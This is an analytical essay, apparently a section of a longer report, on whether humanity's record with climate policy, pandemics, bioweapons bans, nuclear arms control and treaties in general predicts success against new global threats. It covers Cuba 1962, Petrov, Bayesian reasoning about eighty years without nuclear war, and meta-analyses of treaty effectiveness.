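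People may overstate in surveys how much they would pay, because answering costs them nothing. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. In the typical study, the stated amount was 35 per cent higher, and in some it was several times higher. When Washington State voted on actual charges, 59 per cent opposed a carbon tax in 2016 and 57 per cent opposed a carbon fee in 2018. Protests in France in 2018 forced the government to cancel an increase in fuel tax.

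Two Swiss referendums suggest a way to reconcile these results. In 2021 voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. Two years later, 59 per cent approved a net-zero target backed by subsidies. Many people want climate action and will pay for it through general taxation, but they punish politicians who raise the price of petrol, a reaction the survey did not measure.

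Politicians also misjudge public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes found in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) that senior US congressional aides underestimated their constituents' support for limits on carbon emissions. Aides who had more contact with business groups than with mass-membership groups underestimated it more. Voters do constrain climate policy, but less than politicians think, and companies that would lose from such policy help sustain this misperception.

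### A shared genome and hoarded vaccines

On 11 January 2020 a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, without waiting for official approval. Government laboratories in China had held the sequence for more than a week. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day, but by then anyone could download the genome. The American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January. Britain authorised another vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after Zhang's team published the genome. The previous fastest vaccine to be developed, for mumps, took about four years. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use.

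Governments put their own countries first when securing medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. By late April 2020, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of masks, ventilators or other medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. Before vaccines arrived, rich countries had signed contracts for most of the first year's production, and some had ordered several times what they needed in case a vaccine failed. In March 2021, as its hospitals filled, India stopped most exports from the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine maker.

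The international scheme COVAX was supposed to prevent this by buying vaccines for rich and poor countries together and sharing them out by population, beginning with enough for 20 per cent of each country's people. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion, partly because it had relied on the Serum Institute and partly because richer buyers had reached the manufacturers first. By then, more than 70 per cent of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues calculated that if every low-income country had reached COVAX's 20 per cent target, vaccines would have saved 45 per cent more lives in those countries.

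The virus's genome sequence was a best-shot good, since one laboratory could supply it to everyone. Vaccine doses were not a public good, because a dose given in Toronto was not available in Kampala. In 2021, a government that shared its supply left more of its own citizens unprotected, and defending that choice to voters during a deadly wave would have been politically risky.

Sharing vaccines might still have saved rich countries money. *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021) estimated that leaving poor countries unvaccinated could cost the world economy up to $9.2 trillion, with rich countries bearing as much as half. COVAX and its sister programmes for tests and treatments were then short of about $27 billion. The $9.2 trillion was a worst case, but avoiding even a small fraction of that loss would have justified filling the gap. Each rich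 country could recognise this and still leave the others to pay.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025, after three years of talks, WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement to handle the next pandemic better. No country voted against it, and 11 abstained. But the members postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the medicines made from them. No country can ratify the agreement until they settle that annex, as Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains.

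Under the annex, countries where a new disease appears would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences, and in return get a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs. Each side has learned to doubt that the other will do its part. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In November 2021 southern African scientists promptly reported the omicron variant of Covid-19, and within days dozens of governments banned travellers from the region.

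Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, sets out these terms in *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). It also acknowledges that the text does not give WHO the power to impose lockdowns or vaccination, as many opponents had feared it would. The annex has yet to define which manufacturers would take part.

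Negotiators missed their first deadline, May 2026, for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In September they were still discussing which laboratories and databases would belong to the PABS system and what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). He found the mood calm, and some delegations saw no reason to hurry because so much depended on the details. A ninth round of talks ended in November without a final text, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

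The United States will probably not join the resulting agreement. It stopped negotiating in January 2025 and left WHO a year later. It had been the organisation's largest donor, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. American companies could still sign supply contracts, but a system for sharing vaccines would be much weaker without the government that paid for several of the Covid-19 vaccines.

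### A ban without inspectors

The main safeguard against deliberate pandemics is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and began to break it almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and its weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In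 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Ken Alibek, the former deputy head of the Soviet germ weapons agency Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had abandoned its germ weapons in 1969. If his account is typical, the Soviet programme continued partly because the Soviets weren't sure the Americans had stopped, and inspections on both sides might have corrected that. But Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, in which case inspections could only have made them harder to hide.

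Negotiators spent six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits from inspectors. The United States rejected it in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing biodefence research and companies' trade secrets. The first objection was partly valid, because the tank that grows a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a small laboratory can remove the evidence before inspectors arrive. But a programme with tens of thousands of employees would have been much harder to disguise. The Chemical Weapons Convention faces similar problems with factories that have civilian uses, and it has had inspectors since 1997.

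Members set up another working group on verification and compliance in 2022. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban using an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work.

### Telling the causes apart

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that climate policy is decided mainly by conflict within countries, rather than by free riding, the usual explanation for the climate record. In their view, the costs of climate policy fall heavily on a few industries and regions, which organise against it, while the benefits are spread thinly over everyone else. If governments were mainly free riders, they argue, each would watch the others closely and do less when a large emitter dropped out. There is little sign of this. When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States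 would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed.

A defender of the free-riding explanation can fairly reply that countries had little to gain by leaving the Paris agreement, because their pledges required little beyond what they already wanted to do. The American share of climate damage also shows that the incentive to free ride is real. But domestic politics has to be part of the explanation, because American policy has reversed with almost every change of president since 2001 while that incentive stayed the same. The reversals also do lasting harm abroad, because other governments cannot rely on the next president to keep an American promise.

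Unequal harm hinders cooperation most on climate change. The countries that expect to suffer most, such as the Marshall Islands, emit very little and have almost nothing to threaten the others with. In 2020 every government felt endangered by Covid-19, yet governments still outbid one another for scarce masks and vaccines. The concentrated costs that dominate climate politics mattered less for biological weapons, although drug companies lobbied against intrusive inspections. Rivalry was the greater obstacle to controlling those weapons, because each side feared what the other might be hiding and what an inspector might learn.

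All of these agreements were weakly enforced, partly by choice. The United States left WHO and the Paris Agreement within a week of each other in January 2026, and no government penalised it. The EU can charge for carbon at its border because other countries want access to its large market and it is willing to put conditions on that access. Members of the ozone treaty similarly restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it. COVAX had nothing comparable to withhold from the governments that bought vaccines ahead of it.

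## Does the absence of nuclear war show that humanity can cooperate, or that it was lucky?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. This could be because rivals learned to cooperate, because each was too afraid of retaliation to attack, or because a series of accidents happened not to lead to war. Luck would give no reason to expect the same result with another threat, and fear of retaliation helps only against threats where someone can retaliate.

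### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give up the roughly nine it had. An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every nuclear plant that could help make a bomb. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to the UN that June. Baruch added that violators should face certain punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

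Baruch's plan put control before disarmament. The authority would survey the world's uranium, which meant sending inspectors into the Soviet Union, and would take over mines and plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Every state would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, each government would police its own citizens, and the veto would stay.

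Either order left one side exposed. If Baruch's plan broke down halfway, the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners its mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs. If Gromyko's broke down, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without being able to check whether the Soviets were building their own. Soviet officials also expected the West to dominate the authority and use it to hold back Soviet civilian industry. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

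Scholars disagree about whether a deal was ever possible, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several accounts. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years around 1946 as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They blame the failure on Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On either account, a fairer offer might have had a chance.

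The opposing argument is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the terms. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies inside the American project had given him good reason to expect success within a few years. A better timetable could have protected him from being cheated but would not have made him content to stop just short of matching the Americans. This argument seems stronger, but nobody tested it because Washington never offered to disarm at an earlier stage.

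### What the rivals agreed after Cuba

By 1962 each side could devastate the other, although the Americans had far more weapons. That October, American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and after nearly two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

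During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. It cost very little and didn't require either side to give up any weapons.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how to check for them. Kennedy wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and Khrushchev would accept only two or three. They therefore banned the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory, and both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s. France and China refused to sign the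 treaty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for now, but must not help others to get them and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, the rest promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian plants. According to Boudreaux, whose argument Hatz summarises, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else. It also required much less of them than the Baruch Plan had, since neither had to disarm first.

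Four countries had nuclear weapons in early 1963, and Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. Of these, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory. The treaty was only one reason the number stayed low. West Germany and Japan needed a bomb less because the United States protected them, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons work. Kennedy may also have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb.

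Limits on the superpowers' own weapons came later and at first achieved little. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they update regularly, that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. A 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, and a 1991 treaty cut long-range weapons.

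The nine nuclear states had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, 83 per cent fewer than at the peak. But most of the fall, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, happened in the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow had largely stopped being rivals. Arms control treaties made the cuts orderly and let each side check them, but they are weaker evidence that determined enemies will disarm.

### After New START

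New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By November the two countries had no arms-limitation treaty, no informal understanding and no talks about a new one, for the first time since the 1970s, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*

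President Putin had offered to keep the old limits for a year if the Americans did the same. Kommersant reports that the United States declined because it did not want to restrict itself while China was building up. China has about 620 warheads, and *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection of 1,500 by 2035. The worldwide number of usable warheads, which excludes those awaiting dismantlement, had begun to rise long before the treaty lapsed. It rose from a low of 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745 at the start of 2026, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

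On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date, format or limits (Xinhua 2026, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*). *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis published by Portal Obronny, notes that the five permanent members of the Security Council used the same phrase in January 2022, and that talks among the five have produced no measurable arms control since 2010.

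China has a strategic reason to refuse limits on its nuclear weapons. Because it promises never to use them first, its smaller force has to be able to survive an attack, and China relies on concealment to protect it. Portal Obronny argues that the openness any verified treaty requires would help an enemy target these weapons. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits itself.

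Shallower cooperation has lasted better. Washington and Moscow still warn each other of certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. The Americans used theirs on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that their alert was not aimed at Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* recommends extending both arrangements to China. It also suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed even if it loaded every launcher it has. These measures mainly help to prevent an unintended war, the kind that the best-known near misses could have caused.

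### Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962 American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but the submarine's crew never received the message. The Americans did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, thought war might already have begun, and ordered the torpedo made ready. Savitsky then consulted two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

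Witnesses disagree about what happened. Some other officers of the brigade doubted that Savitsky had given such an order. Arkhipov recalled the danger coming later, when the submarine had surfaced and American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns. Savitsky took this for an attack and began to dive and prepare his torpedoes, until Arkhipov realised that the Americans were only signalling. In both versions the crew did not fire, but it is unclear how close they came. Even a nuclear attack on a warship might not have led to a general war.

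Estimates of the risk of war over the whole crisis also differ. Kennedy put the odds at between one in three and even, his aide Theodore Sorensen recalled. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later put them at no more than one in a hundred because he thought both leaders were cautious and in control. But Bundy wrote before Orlov told his story, and the leaders did not control what happened aboard B-59. Bundy's figure is probably too low, though Kennedy's may also be wrong.

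### Petrov, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Tension was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the alarm.

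Petrov, whom many people credit with saving the world, had no power to launch anything. In 2006 Russia's mission to the UN said that no decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single warning system. If so, a mistaken report from Petrov would have alarmed his superiors only until the radars failed to confirm it. The Russian government had an interest in saying this, and frightened leaders with only minutes to decide might not have followed the rules. Still, Cuba was probably the closer call, because the officers of B-59 had a nuclear weapon within reach, whereas several safeguards remained after Petrov.

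Many other incidents are known, including a training tape that made American computers show a Soviet attack and a collision between British and French nuclear submarines. Both are mentioned in an article from CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. The article argues that near misses are a regular result of keeping nuclear weapons ready, though people treat each one as a freak accident. It also finds that "cool heads tend to prevail". The known list is surely incomplete. Scott Sagan searched American archives for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and thought he had found only a small part of what was there, and most other nuclear states reveal far less than the United States.

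### Shlegeris and Shah

The same history leads some people to despair of humanity's judgement and others to trust it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote an imaginary dialogue between the two sides in *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020). He had noticed that pessimists about humanity's judgement, like him, tended to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40 to 80 per cent, and optimists at 1 to 10 per cent.

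Shlegeris's optimist distrusts dramatic stories and prefers questions that two people could have bet on in 1945, such as how many nuclear weapons would be used in war over the next fifty years. None were, so the pessimist would have lost. Shlegeris concedes this but says the pessimist would have won most bets about how people would behave, such as whether somebody would build a doomsday machine. The Soviet Union did build something close to one, the "Dead Hand" system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were killed.

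Shlegeris suggests that he might have given the non-use of nuclear weapons a 30 per cent chance, and that an optimist might have given 5 per cent to reckless acts that he thought 30 per cent likely. If the optimist had given non-use 90 per cent, non-use would favour the optimist's view by three to one (90 to 30), but a single reckless act would favour Shlegeris's by six to one (30 to 5). If these were the only two predictions, the combined evidence would favour Shlegeris's view by two to one.

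The weakness in this argument is the choice of bets, because people who choose them afterwards can easily remember the reckless acts that happened and forget those that didn't. David Manheim replied to Shlegeris's post that a fair list would include bets the pessimist would have lost, such as whether rivals would agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty or whether South Africa would give up its bombs. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, added that deterrence rewards states for looking more trigger-happy than they are. This incentive may explain some alarming behaviour, but not the Dead Hand, which the Soviets kept secret.

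Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, mostly agreed with the optimist. He argued that the lack of very bad failures implies some "filter" that makes them unlikely, even if nobody can identify it. He applied this mainly to accidents, which almost everyone wants to prevent, and less to deliberate conflict, since the Second World War killed about 2 per cent of humanity. He also thought that people do better when more is at stake, but Shlegeris saw no sign that governments handled nuclear weapons better than lesser problems.

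Near misses can support either side. If there were ten serious incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten would be 35 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it would be 90 per cent. A longer list of incidents that all ended safely is therefore evidence that each was less dangerous than it looked, as Shah's filter would suggest. But it also means that dangerous incidents happen more often, as Shlegeris fears. A commenter called Vaniver compared the problem to poker, where one good night doesn't show whether a player is skilful or lucky.

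### What eighty quiet years prove

If the chance of nuclear war is r in every year, the chance of 80 years without one is (1 − r)⁸⁰. The table compares three values of r, using Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each is after 80 years without a nuclear war if all three were equally probable at the start.

| Annual chance of nuclear war | Chance of 80 quiet years | Belief in this rate beforehand | Belief afterwards |
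|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 33% | 63% |
| 1% | 45% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 9% | 33% | 6% |

Eighty years without nuclear war are strong evidence against the 3 per cent rate but do little to distinguish the other two. They are only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, although the second rate is ten times as high. Before those 80 years, the person in the example should have expected a 51 per cent chance of war during them. Afterwards, the person should still expect a 27 per cent chance of war in the next 80 years.

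Published estimates cover a wider range. The CRASSH article lists one of 0.001 to 7 per cent a year for war between the United States and Russia, another of 0.02 to 0.5 per cent for a war arising from a crisis like Cuba, and a third of more than 1 per cent. At a steady 7 per cent, the chance of 80 years without nuclear war would have been 0.3 per cent, so the absence of war nearly rules out that rate, but it does little to narrow the rest of the range. The article settles on about 0.1 per cent, possibly much more, but the estimates are too far apart to justify much confidence in that figure.

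The risk varied from year to year. Suppose it was 0.1 per cent in every year except 1962, when it was one in three, as in Kennedy's lower estimate. The chance of 80 years without nuclear war would be 62 per cent. With Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred for 1962, it would be 91 per cent. The absence of war therefore only slightly favours Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's, and historians have to judge how dangerous the crisis was by what people did at the time.

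If the rate was low, the calculation also does not show why. Deterrence explains much of the restraint between the superpowers, but it explains less well why the United States in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan accepted defeat without using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. A shared norm against using such weapons may have played a part, but so may fear of the other superpower's response.

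### Do only survivors observe?

Some people think that survival proves even less than the table suggests, because of a selection effect. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anyone looking back would find no nuclear wars, however dangerous the past had been. Others think that people are still more likely to be alive to look back if the danger was low, so their existence is evidence of safety.

In the comments under Shlegeris's post, Lukas Finnveden worked through an example with invented numbers. Humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling nuclear weapons:

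| | Everyone survives | 5% survive | Nobody survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competent** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Incompetent** | 10% | 20% | 70% |

People who find that everyone has survived would ordinarily reason that survival was seven times as likely if humanity is competent as if it is not, and so raise their probability of competence from 50 to 87.5 per cent. Finnveden shows that the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence for theories with more observers, gives the same answer.

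Under the "self-sampling assumption", people instead reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers who exist. Suppose there are many worlds, and each outcome happens as often as the table shows. If humanity is competent, 70 out of every 71 people left alive are in worlds where everyone survived, because a ruined world has so few people in it. If humanity is incompetent, 10 out of every 11 still are. Finding oneself in an undamaged world is therefore nearly as likely either way, so the probability of competence rises only to 52 per cent.

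Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right. Finnveden points out that the lower figure depends on counting only people alive now. The two methods would give similar answers if the count included everyone who has ever lived, since those people exist whatever happens later. Nobody has a convincing reason for choosing one group over another, which makes the pessimistic result look unreliable.

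Shah's reply avoids the philosophical dispute. He argued that most nuclear wars would be more likely to kill 10 per cent of people than 90 or 100 per cent, and that the survivors would remember them. To test this, suppose that in the example every failure leads to a war that kills 10 per cent of people. Even under the self-sampling assumption, finding that no war has happened then raises the probability of competence to 87 per cent, almost the ordinary answer. If the war kills half, the figure is 82 per cent, and the selection effect becomes large only when the war would leave hardly any survivors.

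Shlegeris agreed that a nuclear war would probably have left survivors, so the years without one are still evidence against his pessimism. Years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence when the catastrophe would leave no survivors, because how much they count then depends on which assumption is right.

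## How poor is the overall record, and does it predict failure against a new threat?

Ozone, smallpox, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons are famous cases and may not be typical, so researchers have also tried to judge large numbers of treaties together.

### A review of 224 studies

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every quantitative study of treaties between more than two countries. The project took ten years, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Only 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. Those 82 studies supplied 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties.

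Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. According to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, with studies linking it to more child labour and worse human rights practices. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that nobody will punish them for breaking the terms. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had one of the best results on child labour, even though it is a treaty about customs duties.

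Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier says that trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement clause, and that treaties negotiated among about five countries or fewer seemed to do more than those with hundreds of signatories. Effects were largest around signing, much smaller at ratification and absent once the treaty took legal force, which suggests that the attention and persuasion around a negotiation matter more than the law it produces.

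The team announced most of these comparisons in advance, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not choose them after seeing the results. But that plan counted public "naming and shaming" as a kind of enforcement, whereas Poirier's definition requires a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. An earlier review of 90 evaluations, Hoffman and Røttingen's *Assessing the Expected Impact of Global Health Treaties*, also found that treaties succeed on economic matters and fail on social ones. Both its authors worked on the later review, so it is not independent confirmation.

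### Why a treaty's effect is hard to measure

A treaty has an effect only if it changes what countries do, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Researchers usually compare members with non-members, or the same country before and after it joined. Suppose 50 countries would cut their pollution by 20 per cent in any case and 50 would not cut at all. If the first 50 join a treaty and the rest stay out, members will do 20 points better than non-members even though the treaty changed nothing. These comparisons can also make a treaty look less effective than it is, if governments join because a problem is getting worse at home. And when nearly every country joins, as with the Convention on the Rights of the Child, there are hardly any non-members left for comparison.

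Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, applied this reasoning to more optimistic research. Other scholars had observed that states mostly obey their treaties with almost no enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and his co-authors compared this to a school board member who wants to justify cuts to music teaching. She hears equally few mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a rival district that made no cuts, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement they expect to break.

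They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. To show why depth requires enforcement, they model two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the cuts deepen, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. The only penalty for breaking the treaty is that the injured country restores its own tariffs. Restoring them for two rounds is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even restoring them permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

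The model also suggests why trade treaties work well without an enforcement clause. If one country breaks a trade promise, another can retaliate by taxing its exports, whatever the treaty says. Retaliating in kind doesn't help when a government abuses children, because the other country would have to abuse its own children.

Treaties may still constrain governments that were already willing to comply when they joined. The political scientist Jana von Stein argued that this kind of selection explained much of one treaty's apparent influence. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to her study, argues that a treaty can both attract willing governments and constrain them afterwards, and that correcting for selection removed little of the effect. A government that is willing today may become less willing after an election, and a promise on record makes it more awkward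 to change course.

There are three further reasons to read the failure of most treaties cautiously. First, an average can hide a success like the ozone treaty. If one treaty in ten reduced a harm by 80 per cent and the other nine did nothing, the average reduction would be 8 per cent, which a review could easily miss. Second, Hoffman's team compared different outcomes by converting them to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty. A high value can mean that a treaty had a large effect or that the researchers had plenty of data, and governments record trade far more thoroughly than torture. Finally, the link between enforcement and success may not be causal, because governments that already take a problem seriously are more likely to accept penalties. Poirier and Hoffman say that many treaties may have been "insufficiently studied" rather than shown to fail.

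Newer work gives some support to the view that good institutions help a little. In *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness*, Böhmelt (2026) compared the performance of six international environmental organisations with air pollution in the countries they served between 2008 and 2018. Moving from the worst-performing organisation to the best lowered the predicted level of fine particles from about 26.3 to 25.5 units, or 3 per cent. The result survived several corrections for self-selection, but Böhmelt acknowledges that none of his methods fully settles what caused the drop. Organisations with more money and more independence from member governments did better.

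*How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin 2026) points out that many environmental treaties provide for their members to evaluate them. Members can at least measure air quality or fish stocks. Even a perfect evaluator could not tell whether a treaty meant to prevent a rare catastrophe was working, because decades without a disaster are likely whether or not the treaty has lowered an already small risk, as the years without nuclear war showed. This kind of research is therefore least useful for assessing the treaties most relevant to human survival.

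### What the datasets leave out

Reviews of treaties leave out problems for which governments never agreed on a treaty, such as experiments that make dangerous viruses more contagious. Counting these gaps as failures would make the record look worse. But reviews also leave out dangers that people avoided without a treaty, or with one that nobody can evaluate statistically.

The Antarctic Treaty belongs to the last group. In the 1950s seven countries had claims to parts of Antarctica, and those of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1959 these nine countries, with Belgium, Japan and South Africa, agreed to set the claims aside without giving them up, and to ban military bases, weapons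 tests and nuclear explosions. Any of the twelve could inspect any station at any time. Soviet leaders, who would not accept more than two or three inspections a year at home, let American observers into their Antarctic bases. Britain and Argentina stayed in the treaty when they fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982.

There is no comparable case to show what would have happened in Antarctica without the treaty. The continent had little military value, so states gave up almost nothing by showing restraint, and Downs would call it an easy case for cooperation. But overlapping claims had already led to gunfire, and in 1991 the members also gave up something of possible value when they agreed to ban mining.

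The ban on environmental warfare demanded even less. Between 1967 and 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia to prolong the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. A treaty that opened for signature in 1977 prohibits hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". No government is known to have broken it, but none can yet control something as large as a hurricane. The treaty may still become useful, because governments can give up a weapon more easily before any army has it.

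Restraint on human germline editing, which changes genes in a way that children inherit, rests on national laws and professional disapproval. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child was also born from his work. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly permitted it. He Jiankui remains the only scientist known to have started such a pregnancy.

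This is impressive for a rule without a treaty, but there has been little temptation to break it. Parents can avoid most serious inherited diseases by screening embryos instead, and editing can cause unintended mutations. American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025, so the rule may be harder to maintain if the method becomes safe enough to sell.

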